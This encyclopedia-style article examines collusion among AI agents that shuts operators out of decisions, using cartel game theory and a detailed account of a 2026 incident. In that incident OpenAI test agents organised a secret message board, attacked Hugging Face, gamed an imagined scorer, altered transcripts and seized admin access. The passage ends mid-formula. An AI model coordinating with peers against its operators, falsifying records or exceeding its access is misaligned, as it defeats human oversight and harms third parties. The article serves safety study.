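# Collusion between AI agents that shuts human operators out of decisions

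## How a group of agents can leave its operators out of a decision

AI agents collude when they coordinate in a way that serves them or a shared aim, against the intent of the people who deployed them or the rules of the setting they work in. The idea comes from economics, where collusion usually means rival firms acting together to keep prices up. It matters for AI safety because companies now run many agents side by side, and agents that work well together can settle a matter before any person has a real say in it.

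An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps with little supervision. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's work as a loop in which a language model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Several agents form a multi-agent system once one of them can affect what another does or knows. A direct message is enough, as is a file that both can read and write. Ten instances of the same model count as ten agents, and any two of them could form a coalition, which is the subset of agents that colludes.

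The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and is entitled to direct, check and stop it. An operator is excluded from a decision when it can no longer change the outcome, even if it still signs the decision off. Collusion and exclusion need separate evidence because either can happen without the other.

### What separates collusion from its neighbours

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists collusion as one of three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two coding agents overwrite each other's files. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when each draws freely on a shared budget until none of them can finish. In collusion, the problem is that the agents do cooperate.

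Miscoordination calls for different remedies from collusion and conflict. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats miscoordination as an engineering problem that shared standards and good error handling can reduce, but attributes collusion and conflict to the agents' incentives. It also claims that under certain conditions agents will inevitably drift towards whatever behaviour is rewarded, regardless of their safety training. That claim is about ideal maximisers, which language-model agents resemble only loosely. The narrower point about incentives seems right, though, and it implies that a better channel between agents may make collusion easier even as it reduces miscoordination.

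Useful cooperation can be hard to tell apart from collusion. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated tasks that require them to work as a single team, and gave some of them a private channel. In a classroom exercise, one agent with no instruction to favour its partner used the channel to claim a poster-copying job and suggest its partner pick something else, so that they would not duplicate work. Another agent, whose prompt did encourage a side goal, proposed that the pair keep nudging the others towards the posters while it went off to prank the teacher. Both messages were private, but the first reads like ordinary division of labour.

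*Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, concludes that collusion and cooperation can't be told apart by their structure, only by whose interests count. For example, if a monitoring system reports a misbehaving agent to human auditors, the agent loses, so from its side the monitor and the auditors have colluded. The essay adds that developers train agents to coordinate on large coding projects, and that agents can use the same abilities to collude.

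A reader of the essay replied that collusion simply means a secret agreement. This definition lets an investigator look for concealment without first settling what everyone ought to want. It also covers much of what researchers fear most. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026), for example, is about secret collusion, in which agents covertly steer outcomes, suppress information or undermine oversight. But the definition fits the largest known case poorly. In July 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents organised on an unsanctioned message board, and some 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The essay's author points out that those agents rarely seemed to be hiding from humans, yet almost everyone calls what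 they did collusion.

A definition based on the operator's intent and the rules of the setting covers that case, but applying it requires knowing what the operator intended. Operators leave a great deal unsaid, and agents will sometimes coordinate in ways that nobody had thought to allow or forbid.

An agent that ignores an instruction on its own has not colluded, however much damage it does, because collusion requires at least two agents. The distinction matters in practice because a common safeguard against an unreliable agent is to have a second one check it, which fails if the two work together. Hammond and colleagues note that many AI safety proposals rely in this way on a lack of cooperation between systems. Agents can also collude while each follows its own instructions exactly, as pricing agents do when their only instruction is to earn as much as possible.

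An operator who chooses to delegate decisions is not being excluded from them either. Because people cannot approve every step of a long chain of actions, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at points chosen by how risky and how reversible each action is, with fewer approvals as agents prove reliable. An operator who delegates this way knows which decisions the agents are making and can take them back. Delegation becomes exclusion when the agents make decisions the operator did not delegate, or keep making decisions the operator has tried to take back.

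### Three settings

In a market, rival firms each run an agent that sets prices or bids. The standard example is German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms that were simpler than today's agents. Reid and colleagues report that margins then rose by roughly 36% where two or three stations competed, even though the algorithms had no explicit channel of communication.

Agents that negotiate for opposing parties could also collude by deceiving the people they represent. Suppose a manufacturer's agent and a supplier's agent are negotiating a delivery contract, and both score well when a deal closes quickly. They could settle early on terms that neither company would have picked, and each could then tell its own company that the other will not concede more. Human go-betweens face the same temptation. Most of the bargaining failures that Reid and colleagues catalogue are instead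 conflicts, in which an agent deceives the other side, for instance by claiming to have finished a job that it has not.

The last setting is a team of agents inside one organisation that are all supposed to pursue the same goal. Nakamura and colleagues simulated hospital patient transfers and the allocation of software tickets, the small work items that a programming team divides up. Two agents could agree to keep the easy tickets and leave the slow ones to the rest of the team. Few organisations deliberately connected agents across departments in mid-2026, judging by Reid and colleagues' industry interviews. The main exception was coding tools that start several worker agents at once. But agents can also encounter one another through shared documents, calendars and code, even if nobody designed them as a team.

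*Colosseum* has an exact definition for this setting. Let F be the score that the operator wants the team to maximise. Let x* be the set of choices that the team would make in normal operation, and x the set that results when a coalition of two or more agents departs from it while the others carry on as before. The coalition is Δ-collusive, for some positive number Δ, if

F(x*) − F(x) ≥ Δ.

In words, the coalition's choices leave the operator worse off by at least Δ. Incompetence could also cause a loss that large, which is a reason to read the agents' messages as well as the score, as Nakamura and colleagues do.

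### Who loses

The formula measures a loss to the operator, but in a price cartel the firms that run the pricing agents usually earn more. Reid and colleagues single out this kind of collusion as unusual among the failures they describe because it typically benefits the organisation that deployed the agents, at the expense of consumers and the market.

This distinction matters because most of the older evidence on collusion between algorithms comes from markets. That evidence can show that automated systems come to coordinate, and under what conditions, but not that they act against their operators. If a petrol company's algorithm learns to keep prices up, it is doing what the company wanted, though perhaps illegally, and the company can reset the price whenever it likes. Customers are worse off, but they have not been shut out of a decision, because the price was never theirs to set.

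The two kinds of harm also give different people a reason to investigate. A hospital whose agents shirk has a strong reason to find out. A firm whose pricing agent colludes has less reason, so customers, competitors or a regulator have to detect it. In a negotiation, either kind of harm is possible. The two agents may enrich both operators at a third party's expense, or they may act against the interests of one or both operators.

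A claim that agents shut out their own operators needs evidence from cases in which the operator's own aim was set back, or in which the operator tried to change the outcome and could not. Hammond and colleagues define collusion broadly enough to allow for such cases. Classic definitions concern rivals who would otherwise compete, but their report also includes agents whose interests already fit together but who are jointly misaligned, meaning that they share an aim people do not want them to pursue.

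### How coordination can last without an agreement

The cartel literature's account of why coordination lasts carries over to AI agents, and a small example shows the main ideas. Two petrol stations stand on the same road, and each sets its price once a day. If both charge the high price, each earns 10. If both charge the low price, each earns 4. If only one charges the low price, it takes all the trade and earns 15, and the other earns nothing.

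On any single day, the low price is the better choice whatever the other station does, since 15 is more than 10 and 4 is more than 0. Both stations therefore charge it, and neither can gain by changing its price alone. Game theorists call a combination of choices with that property a Nash equilibrium. Here it is also the competitive benchmark, the outcome to expect if each agent responds only to its own immediate interest.

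But the stations face the same choice every day and can react to what happened earlier, which makes this a repeated game. Suppose each station charges the high price as long as the other does, and switches permanently to the low price once the other undercuts it. A station that undercuts then earns 5 more today and 6 less on every later day.

Whether undercutting is worth it depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values the next round compared with this one. At 0.9, a profit of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now, and the future losses from undercutting add up to 54, more than the 5 gained. At 0.1, those losses add up to less than 1, so undercutting is worth it. The high price is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if the agents are patient enough, even though it isn't one in any single round. How patient they have to be depends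 on the payoffs and on how quickly each can see what the other has done.

The two stations are colluding tacitly, since neither has sent the other a message. Tacit collusion needs no exchanged agreement because the way each agent expects the others to react sustains it. In explicit collusion, agents send each other messages agreeing on what to do. Collusion is still explicit if they hide those messages inside innocent-looking text, but it is harder to find.

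Hammond and colleagues warn that the distinction between tacit and explicit collusion may be less clear for AI systems, whose communication can look very different from ours. They also point out that two agents' choices can match because of a common cause. Two copies of one model might both charge the high price only because they had the same training. If neither would respond to a price cut by the other, the high price doesn't depend on what either expects the other to do, and the pattern only resembles tacit collusion.

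### Formal and effective exclusion

Exclusion is formal when the agents make a decision and carry it out without asking the operator. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between recommending an action and executing it, and observes that permission to execute removes a chance to review the action first. A system may also have technical access beyond what anyone authorised, so an audit of formal exclusion has to cover what the agents can do as well as what the written rules allow.

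Agents can shut operators out of a decision by fixing the options, the facts or the timing beforehand, even if a person still approves it. For example, a hospital manager might have to approve every patient transfer that a team of agents proposes. The agents could agree on one plan and drop the alternatives, so that the manager sees a single proposal and a deadline. They could offer three plans with bed figures that make two look unsafe. Or they could send the request after the ambulance has left. In each case, the record would contain the manager's approval even though the agents had already settled the outcome.

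Several recent works on oversight describe the same gap without assuming that the agents collude. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise approval risks becoming a formality, and the person who gave it may take the blame for something they couldn't control. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) emphasizes that a human "in the loop" has little control if the evidence is wrong or the consequential change has already happened. Its requirements for oversight include a checkpoint that can stop the action and an independent basis for judgment.

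A coalition threatens the independence requirement most. A manager who doubts one agent's bed figures will probably ask another agent, and if that agent belongs to the coalition, its answer will make the manager more confident without adding any information. Timing problems are worst in negotiations between companies. Reid and colleagues note that once an agent has made a binding commitment to another organisation, its own operator cannot reverse it alone. The operator must then rely on the other side's goodwill, a contractual dispute or the courts.

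*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements "fictional human oversight" when they still appear to give humans control but their actual control weakens. It proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently. For a particular decision, the test can be as simple as asking whether anything different would have happened if the operator had reached the opposite view.

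Operators can also gradually lose influence over decisions without any collusion between agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how people supervise automated systems and argues that oversight wears down the people doing it. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. They accept wrong suggestions, and they agree more readily with a proposal if they see it before forming their own view. A tired approver can still refuse, so this is not strictly exclusion, but the decisions may be much the same as if the approver had been excluded. A thousand approvals, each given within seconds, show weak oversight. To show collusion, an investigator would also need evidence that the agents had coordinated what the approver saw or when they saw it.

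## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

The largest known case of collusion between AI agents began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each of them to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. More than half of this group joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

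Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026. One is the investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, working with the safety lab Redwood Research. The other is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published alongside a longer technical report.

### What the agents wanted

Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board.

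Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. Some had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they believed that an automated scorer would also check their records to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag. Instead, the group spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer it imagined. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find information about how the scorer worked.

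### How the group governed itself

Late on 8 July, an agent started the main board to ask for ideas about a task it had concluded was impossible. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task introduced itself. It had a much larger budget, so it could work for much longer before its run ended. The founder shared its notes with the newcomer, which became the group's main coordinator.

METR estimates that this coordinator sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were directing the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that took on its assignments often delegated parts of them, so its influence extended beyond its own messages. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work traceable to the coordinator.

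Most agents did not need an order to join the attack, however. METR had an AI system label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and a direct assignment or a division of labour in only 25. (An agent could have several motives.)

The agents also made rules for sharing resources. An agent could own a file or a line of work, which the others were then supposed to leave alone. Agents used HOLD to tell others to wait, GO to tell them to proceed, and VETO to block a proposal. In one case, a file that a team depended on had disappeared and its owner had gone silent. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no agent vetoed the plan. The owner later came back and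 thanked it.

The rules sometimes failed. One agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a high-stakes proposal and took their silence as approval. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. OpenAI also quotes a complaint that an agent was blocking a shared queue and had ignored requests to pause.

By 13 July the agents had a problem with false orders. One had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it had not intended. An agent coordinating much of that day's work then announced that future GO orders would need a cryptographic signature, which lets a reader check who sent a message. At least 19 agents adopted signatures and sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. A signature could show which agent sent an order, but not whether that agent had the right to give it. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed order without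 checking the signature. According to METR, a later set of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and started signing their messages too.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into volunteering. Recruiters also pressured agents that had already seen their flag by illegitimate means. The group called these agents "poisoned" because it assumed the scorer would disqualify them.

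One poisoned agent promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly end its chances, then tried to put it off for two hours. A peer urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. In its written reasoning, the agent described a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget and weighed this against fairness and the value of the result to the group. It appears to have decided to run the experiment, but METR could not confirm that it did. Another agent volunteered for a test that might crash it permanently and promised to report back. Its record stops soon after the test began, and within minutes its peers were warning one another not to repeat the test.

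Some of these volunteers gave up little, because they already rated their own prospects near zero. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments removed its own version minutes before handing in its work, because it judged that the risk to its score outweighed what the group would learn.

But METR also found agents freely sharing discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and it did not notice any that used the shared work while working only for themselves. We would not expect this behaviour if each agent cared only about its own score. Other agents even persuaded one with a very large remaining budget to agree to end its run early for an experiment.

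### Peers' consent in place of the operator's

The agents thought they needed each other's permission, even for a minor decision about an email. One agent found that a system the group had broken into held email credentials, and it considered politely emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past a security barrier), so it asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first one obeyed.

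The veto probably spared a stranger a deceptive email. But neither agent had the right to decide, since OpenAI had not authorised them to use the system or the credentials. If the board had approved the email, the first agent would presumably have treated that as permission. The agent that objected to emailing a researcher under false pretences also had the same name as the one that had helped break into Hugging Face's systems by finding working credentials and the first way to extract data from the company's servers.

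OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because its instructions covered only the test program. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent welcomed this as authorisation and carried on.

Some agents treated the lack of an objection as permission. One agent had obtained credentials for a cloud service. It noted that there were no HOLDs and that the board did not prohibit using the credentials, and it concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to.

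Agents hardly ever considered asking or telling a human. METR ran an automated search through all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning. It found between three and six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a person, and none of an agent doing so. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* also reports that only a handful of agents considered it and none followed through.

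The agents in those few cases gave different reasons for not reporting to a human. One thought it was not its task to report exposed credentials. Others saw no easy way to reach anybody, though they didn't look for one. Some reported to the board instead, including an agent that found a private key in logs and called for urgent containment. A well-marked route to a human might have produced a few reports, but nobody has tested this on these agents.

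At least one agent recognised the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and refused to take part. OpenAI says that some agents left, and it quotes two that called the activity unethical or something they should not do. It says others took destructive action to stop transfers of private data. However, METR found that of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. The agents that left told no one outside the group, so OpenAI got no warning from them.

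### Whether the agents meant to shut people out

Some evidence supports reading the incident as a revolt against human control. The agents knew they were acting outside their instructions, and they often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% succeeded in places, leaving transcripts that show an action or a result that was not real. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests.

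The agents' own reasoning suggests a narrower aim. In the cases METR saw, agents that discussed altering their transcripts always wanted to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI's technical report also describes little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, compared the agents to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to replace it.

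The agents made a few attempts to deceive people, mostly at Hugging Face. For example, they gave malicious changes harmless-sounding descriptions. One agent considered keeping a method off the board, apparently because wider use might lead someone to fix the flaw it relied on. METR's searches could easily have missed stronger examples if there were only a few.

Training may explain much of the cooperation. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR's terms did not allow it to investigate further. OpenAI itself says it trained the internal research model behind most of the activity for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things. During that training, some agents without an approved way to communicate improvised one, and the training process rewarded them for it. An agent with this history might take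 a peer's assignment for a legitimate instruction without aiming to escape human control.

The agents' motive matters less to an operator than it might seem, because a transcript altered to fool a scorer will also mislead a person who reads it. METR's investigators were working from those transcripts. The incident counts as collusion whatever the agents thought of humans, but whether they excluded OpenAI from decisions depends on what the company could still do.

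### What OpenAI could still change

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. Agents had been leaving one another notes during training since 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how the company missed several warning signs during these weeks and failed to act on them.

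The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. Two days later OpenAI replaced the affected system, which erased the message board. OpenAI allowed the tests to restart on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were communicating again by a different method. They did not need to remember the old board to do this. The agent that started the main new board did not know that others had set up a smaller one about five hours earlier. Erasing the messages did not change what the internal research model had learned, and OpenAI notes that this model had gone through training while the earlier board existed.

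OpenAI could have stopped the runs throughout this period, but it did not understand what the agents were doing. It began stopping the runs soon after a new alert on 19 July, and by 25 July it had shut down all training and use of the internal research model. OpenAI already had systems that monitor agents' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

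The agents did formally exclude OpenAI from some decisions, though. Nobody at the company had a say in whether to attack Hugging Face, and stopping the runs afterwards could not undo the theft of data and credentials.

OpenAI did not deliberately end the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects an outside process killed them. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

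The following week is more relevant to whether agents can shut operators out. According to OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters on 19 July. On the same day, agents running on a different internal model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to another of the company's systems. If agents control an operator's infrastructure, the operator's instructions to stop may no longer work. They worked in this case, but METR did not examine that week, so the only detailed account is OpenAI's.

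### How far the evidence goes

OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dates from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI responded, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Three investigators spent a total of six days on site, and they could not run the internal research model themselves. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

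METR's terms also excluded the question of whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, though METR does mention reports that other companies' agents have improvised message boards. On 4 September 2026, nine days after the two accounts came out, Von Arx and colleagues reported a separate group of agents.

The findings changed as OpenAI supplied more data. The transcripts that METR had on its second visit covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, by OpenAI's estimate. The final set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the main board. The investigators learned only on their third visit that some of the transcripts contained false entries.

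Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in that time, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analysis agents overlooked data, reported differences between datasets that did not exist, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One of them played down a deceptive change that an agent had submitted to Hugging Face's code. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it made the same mistake as the agents it was studying by suggesting that the change was less worrying because the board had approved it.

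METR saw no sign that the analysis agents lied, but is not confident it would have noticed. Axios reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, semi-jokingly called the effort a "slop-vestigation".

These problems affect some findings less than others. The number of messages and the wording of the orders come fairly directly from the records. Claims about motives are weaker because they rely on agents stating their aims, and on labels that an AI system assigned and the investigators had little time to check. The evidence that the agents obeyed one another is therefore stronger than the evidence that they had no interest in evading people.

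Critics of the terms argued that a review is not independent if the company under review chooses its scope, can redact the result and decides whether to invite the reviewers back. Some wanted reviewers to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that official accident investigators have, required by law if companies will not grant it voluntarily.

METR concedes that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. It took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. However, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when they pointed out gaps, and gave them far more data than it had at first. Without OpenAI's cooperation, outsiders would know little about how the agents organised themselves,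 but an official investigation would not have to depend on it.

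## Working out whether collusion would hold

A coalition of self-interested agents lasts only while each member does better by staying than by leaving. An assessor can write that condition as an inequality, put in estimates for a particular system, and see how much those estimates would have to change before the coalition broke up. The result is rough, but it shows which features of the system most affect whether the coalition holds.

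### How patient the agents have to be

Each of the two petrol stations earns 10 a day when both charge the high price and 4 when both charge the low price. If one undercuts alone, it earns 15 and the other earns nothing. Each station charges the high price until the other undercuts it, then switches permanently to the low price. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

Let d be the discount factor. If neither station ever undercuts, each expects

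10 + 10d + 10d² + … = 10/(1 − d).

A station that undercuts today earns 15 now and 4 on every later day. Keeping the high price is at least as good if

10/(1 − d) ≥ 15 + 4d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 10 ≥ 15 − 11d, so the discount factor d must be at least 5/11, or about 0.45.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for this threshold. It is the gain from undercutting once (here 15 − 10) divided by the gap between the undercutting profit and the punishment profit (15 − 4). The betrayed station's payoff of 0 is not in the formula because a station deciding whether to undercut does not expect to be betrayed. That payoff matters more at the start, when neither station knows whether the other will go along with the high price.

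The stations must also be willing to carry out the threat. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), treats this as a separate condition. Grim trigger meets it here because the best reply to a low price is a low price. No other punishment would work better, because a station can always earn at least 4 a day by charging the low price.

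The threshold rises with the number of sellers. Ivaldi and colleagues consider n firms that sell the same product at the same cost and share the profit equally. A firm that undercuts takes the whole market for one period, after which a price war cuts everyone's profit to zero. If the total profit is 1, staying is worth (1/n)/(1 − d) and undercutting is worth 1, so collusion holds only if

d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

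Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, three need 0.67 and ten need 0.9. By this rule, the 1,200 agents that organised themselves in July 2026 would have needed more than 0.999. But the rule applies to rivals that divide a fixed profit and can each take the others' shares. An agent that posted a useful discovery on the message board usually lost nothing, so adding agents did not make the group harder to hold together in the same way. An assessor should therefore check what a defector could take from the others before relying on the number of agents as a safeguard.

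Slow reactions make collusion harder. If each petrol station needs T days to notice and answer a price cut, the undercutter earns 15 on each of those days, and the threshold becomes the T-th root of 5/11, which is 0.89 for a week's delay. Software agents can often react within seconds, and few would value a profit a minute from now much less than an immediate one, so impatience alone will seldom stop them from colluding.

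The prospect of the relationship ending may stop the agents from colluding. If there is a 10% chance each round that the operator shuts down or reassigns one of them, an agent that values all rounds equally should still behave as if its discount factor d were 0.9. If both agents know which round is the last, each will undercut in it, because the other cannot punish it afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Uncertainty about the future also matters. Dal Bó (2007) showed in *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations* that collusive prices and profits fall when the discount factor becomes more volatile.

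### What the threshold does not predict

Patient agents can sustain many outcomes besides the high price. By the folk theorem, if the players in a repeated game are patient enough, they can sustain in equilibrium nearly any outcome that they could produce together and that gives each of them more than it could secure alone.

For the petrol stations, that means almost any split in which both average more than 4 a day. They could take turns undercutting and average 7.5 each. One station could undercut every other day without its rival retaliating, so that it averaged 12.5 and the rival 5. The rival would accept this because a permanent price war would leave it with 4. Charging the low price every day also remains an equilibrium, however patient the stations are.

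A discount factor above the threshold therefore shows only that collusion could last if it began. Ivaldi and colleagues state that economic theory gives little guidance on whether an industry will reach a collusive equilibrium, or which one. A discount factor below the threshold is more informative, because it means selfish agents could not sustain the high price even if they had agreed on it.

AI agents may find it easier than firms to settle on the same equilibrium, because they often share a model, a prompt and a training history. Any of these could make one arrangement the obvious choice for all of them. The theory doesn't account for this, so an assessor has to look at what the agents do when they first interact.

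### When agents cannot see what the others did

So far each station has always seen the other's price. Suppose instead that it detects an undercut only with probability r, and that it never raises a false alarm. Keppo and colleagues derive the threshold for this case too. With the petrol stations' payoffs it is

d ≥ 5/(5 + 6r).

The stations need a discount factor of at least 5/11 (about 0.45) when r = 1, 0.63 when r = 0.5, and 0.89 when r = 0.1. If they can never detect an undercut, collusion won't hold however patient they are.

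Colluders can also end up punishing each other when nobody has cheated. In Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), firms choose how much to produce and cannot see each other's output. They see only the market price, which falls both when a firm overproduces and when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to competitive output for a fixed time and then resume colluding.

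In the model's equilibrium, no firm ever cheats. Every firm can work out that a low price must have come from weak demand, but they start a price war anyway. If they let low prices pass, each firm could overproduce and blame the market, and the collusion would collapse. Green and Porter concluded that repeated price wars, which regulators had often taken as a sign of failed attempts to form a cartel, can be part of how a working cartel sustains itself. Likewise, an occasional breakdown in coordination between AI agents does not show that their coalition has dissolved.

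Ivaldi and colleagues present a simpler version with two firms. Demand sometimes vanishes for a period, so a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether its rival undercut it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the price war has to last two periods if demand vanishes 20% of the time, and eight periods if it vanishes 40% of the time. Once demand vanishes half the time, collusion fails at any discount factor below 1.

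A simple strategy can be enough for the agents to do as well as this setting allows. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, proved that some of the best symmetric schemes in the Green–Porter model use only two output levels and a rule for switching between them based on the market price. Agents that alternate between two steady patterns of behaviour may therefore be worth a closer look.

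Noise can also reverse the usual finding that fast reactions help a cartel. In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, Sannikov and Skrzypacz studied two firms that make the same product and choose how much to produce. They proved that if noisy information arrives continuously and the firms can respond to it quickly, collusion is impossible, even if the firms can pay each other compensation. The result assumes that the information is noisy and that no sudden, revealing events occur, so it does not cover agents that read each other's exact actions in a shared log.

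The experimental study *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* supports the broad point that monitoring makes collusion easier. But participants' behaviour fitted permanent price wars better than the temporary ones in Green and Porter's model, so the model may describe the logic of a cartel better than it describes how participants punish one another.

### A coalition that bypasses its operator

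Similar arithmetic applies when the coalition harms its own operator. The following illustrative model uses invented numbers. Suppose several agents handle a company's purchasing and have started to settle among themselves some orders that a manager is supposed to decide.

Each agent gains g per round from colluding. In each round, an audit detects the coalition with probability q. If it does, each agent receives a penalty L and the coalition ends. A member can instead report the others, in which case it receives a reward w, escapes the penalty and leaves the coalition.

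Let V be the value of staying in the coalition. A member gains g this round, loses L with probability q, and is still in the coalition next round with probability 1 − q. So V = g − qL + d(1 − q)V, which gives

V = (g − qL)/(1 − d(1 − q)).

Collusion holds if V is at least w. The table uses g = 1, L = 5 and d = 0.95, and shows the threshold reward, above which a member would rather report. In the last column, the operator can still impose the penalty but can no longer break up the coalition, so the value of staying becomes (g − qL)/(1 − d).

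| Chance of discovery per round (q) | Threshold reward if discovery ends the coalition | Threshold reward if the coalition continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 7.7 | 15 |
| 0.10 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 0.20 the expected penalty equals the gain, so any reward, however small, is enough to make quitting the better choice. If discovery is more likely than that, members do better to quit even without a reward. This break-even point, g/L, does not depend on how patient the agents are. More patient agents value a profitable coalition more highly, but they still lose by joining an unprofitable one.

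Finding coalitions more often lowers the threshold reward more than raising the penalty does. If the operator starts at q = 0.05 and doubles L to 10, the threshold falls from 7.7 to 5.1. Doubling q instead lowers it to 3.4. Both changes double the expected penalty, but more frequent discovery also ends the coalition sooner.

It is easy to overestimate q, because an audit can fail to detect collusion in the rounds it covers. If the operator audits 20% of rounds and each audit has a 50% chance of recognising the collusion, q is 0.10. If the auditor is an agent in the coalition, q is close to zero however many audits it performs.

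The penalty and the reward also have to matter to the agents. A fine can deter a company, but an AI agent may care only about its score on the current task. If it expects its run to end soon, or believes it has already failed, L may be close to zero. A generous reward might lead an agent to invent a coalition, or to start one in order to report it. Competition authorities' leniency programmes, which spare cartel members that confess, rely on a similar calculation.

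Members may also take into account the risk that another member will report first. Suppose a coalition has ten members, q is 0.05, and each of the other nine has a 1% chance per round of reporting for reasons of its own. If the penalty for being reported is the same as the penalty for being caught, the threshold reward drops from 7.7 to about 1.9. Under the same assumptions, a much larger group should break up almost immediately.

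In July 2026, though, METR found no agent that alerted a human among those it studied. One explanation is that the agents had no obvious reward for reporting. Another is that they ran on very few models, so if one agent was disposed to stay silent, nearly all of them were. Adding members makes a coalition more fragile only if some of them are likely to behave differently from the others.

### When agents care about each other

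All these thresholds assume that each agent cares only about its own payoff. Some of the July 2026 agents apparently gave up their own chances for the group, so the assumption can fail in ways that make collusion easier.

Suppose each petrol station adds a times the other's profit to its own when it compares outcomes. If both charge the high price, each values the result at 10 + 10a. If one undercuts, it values the result at 15, because the other earns nothing. The high price is the better reply to a high price if

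10 + 10a ≥ 15,

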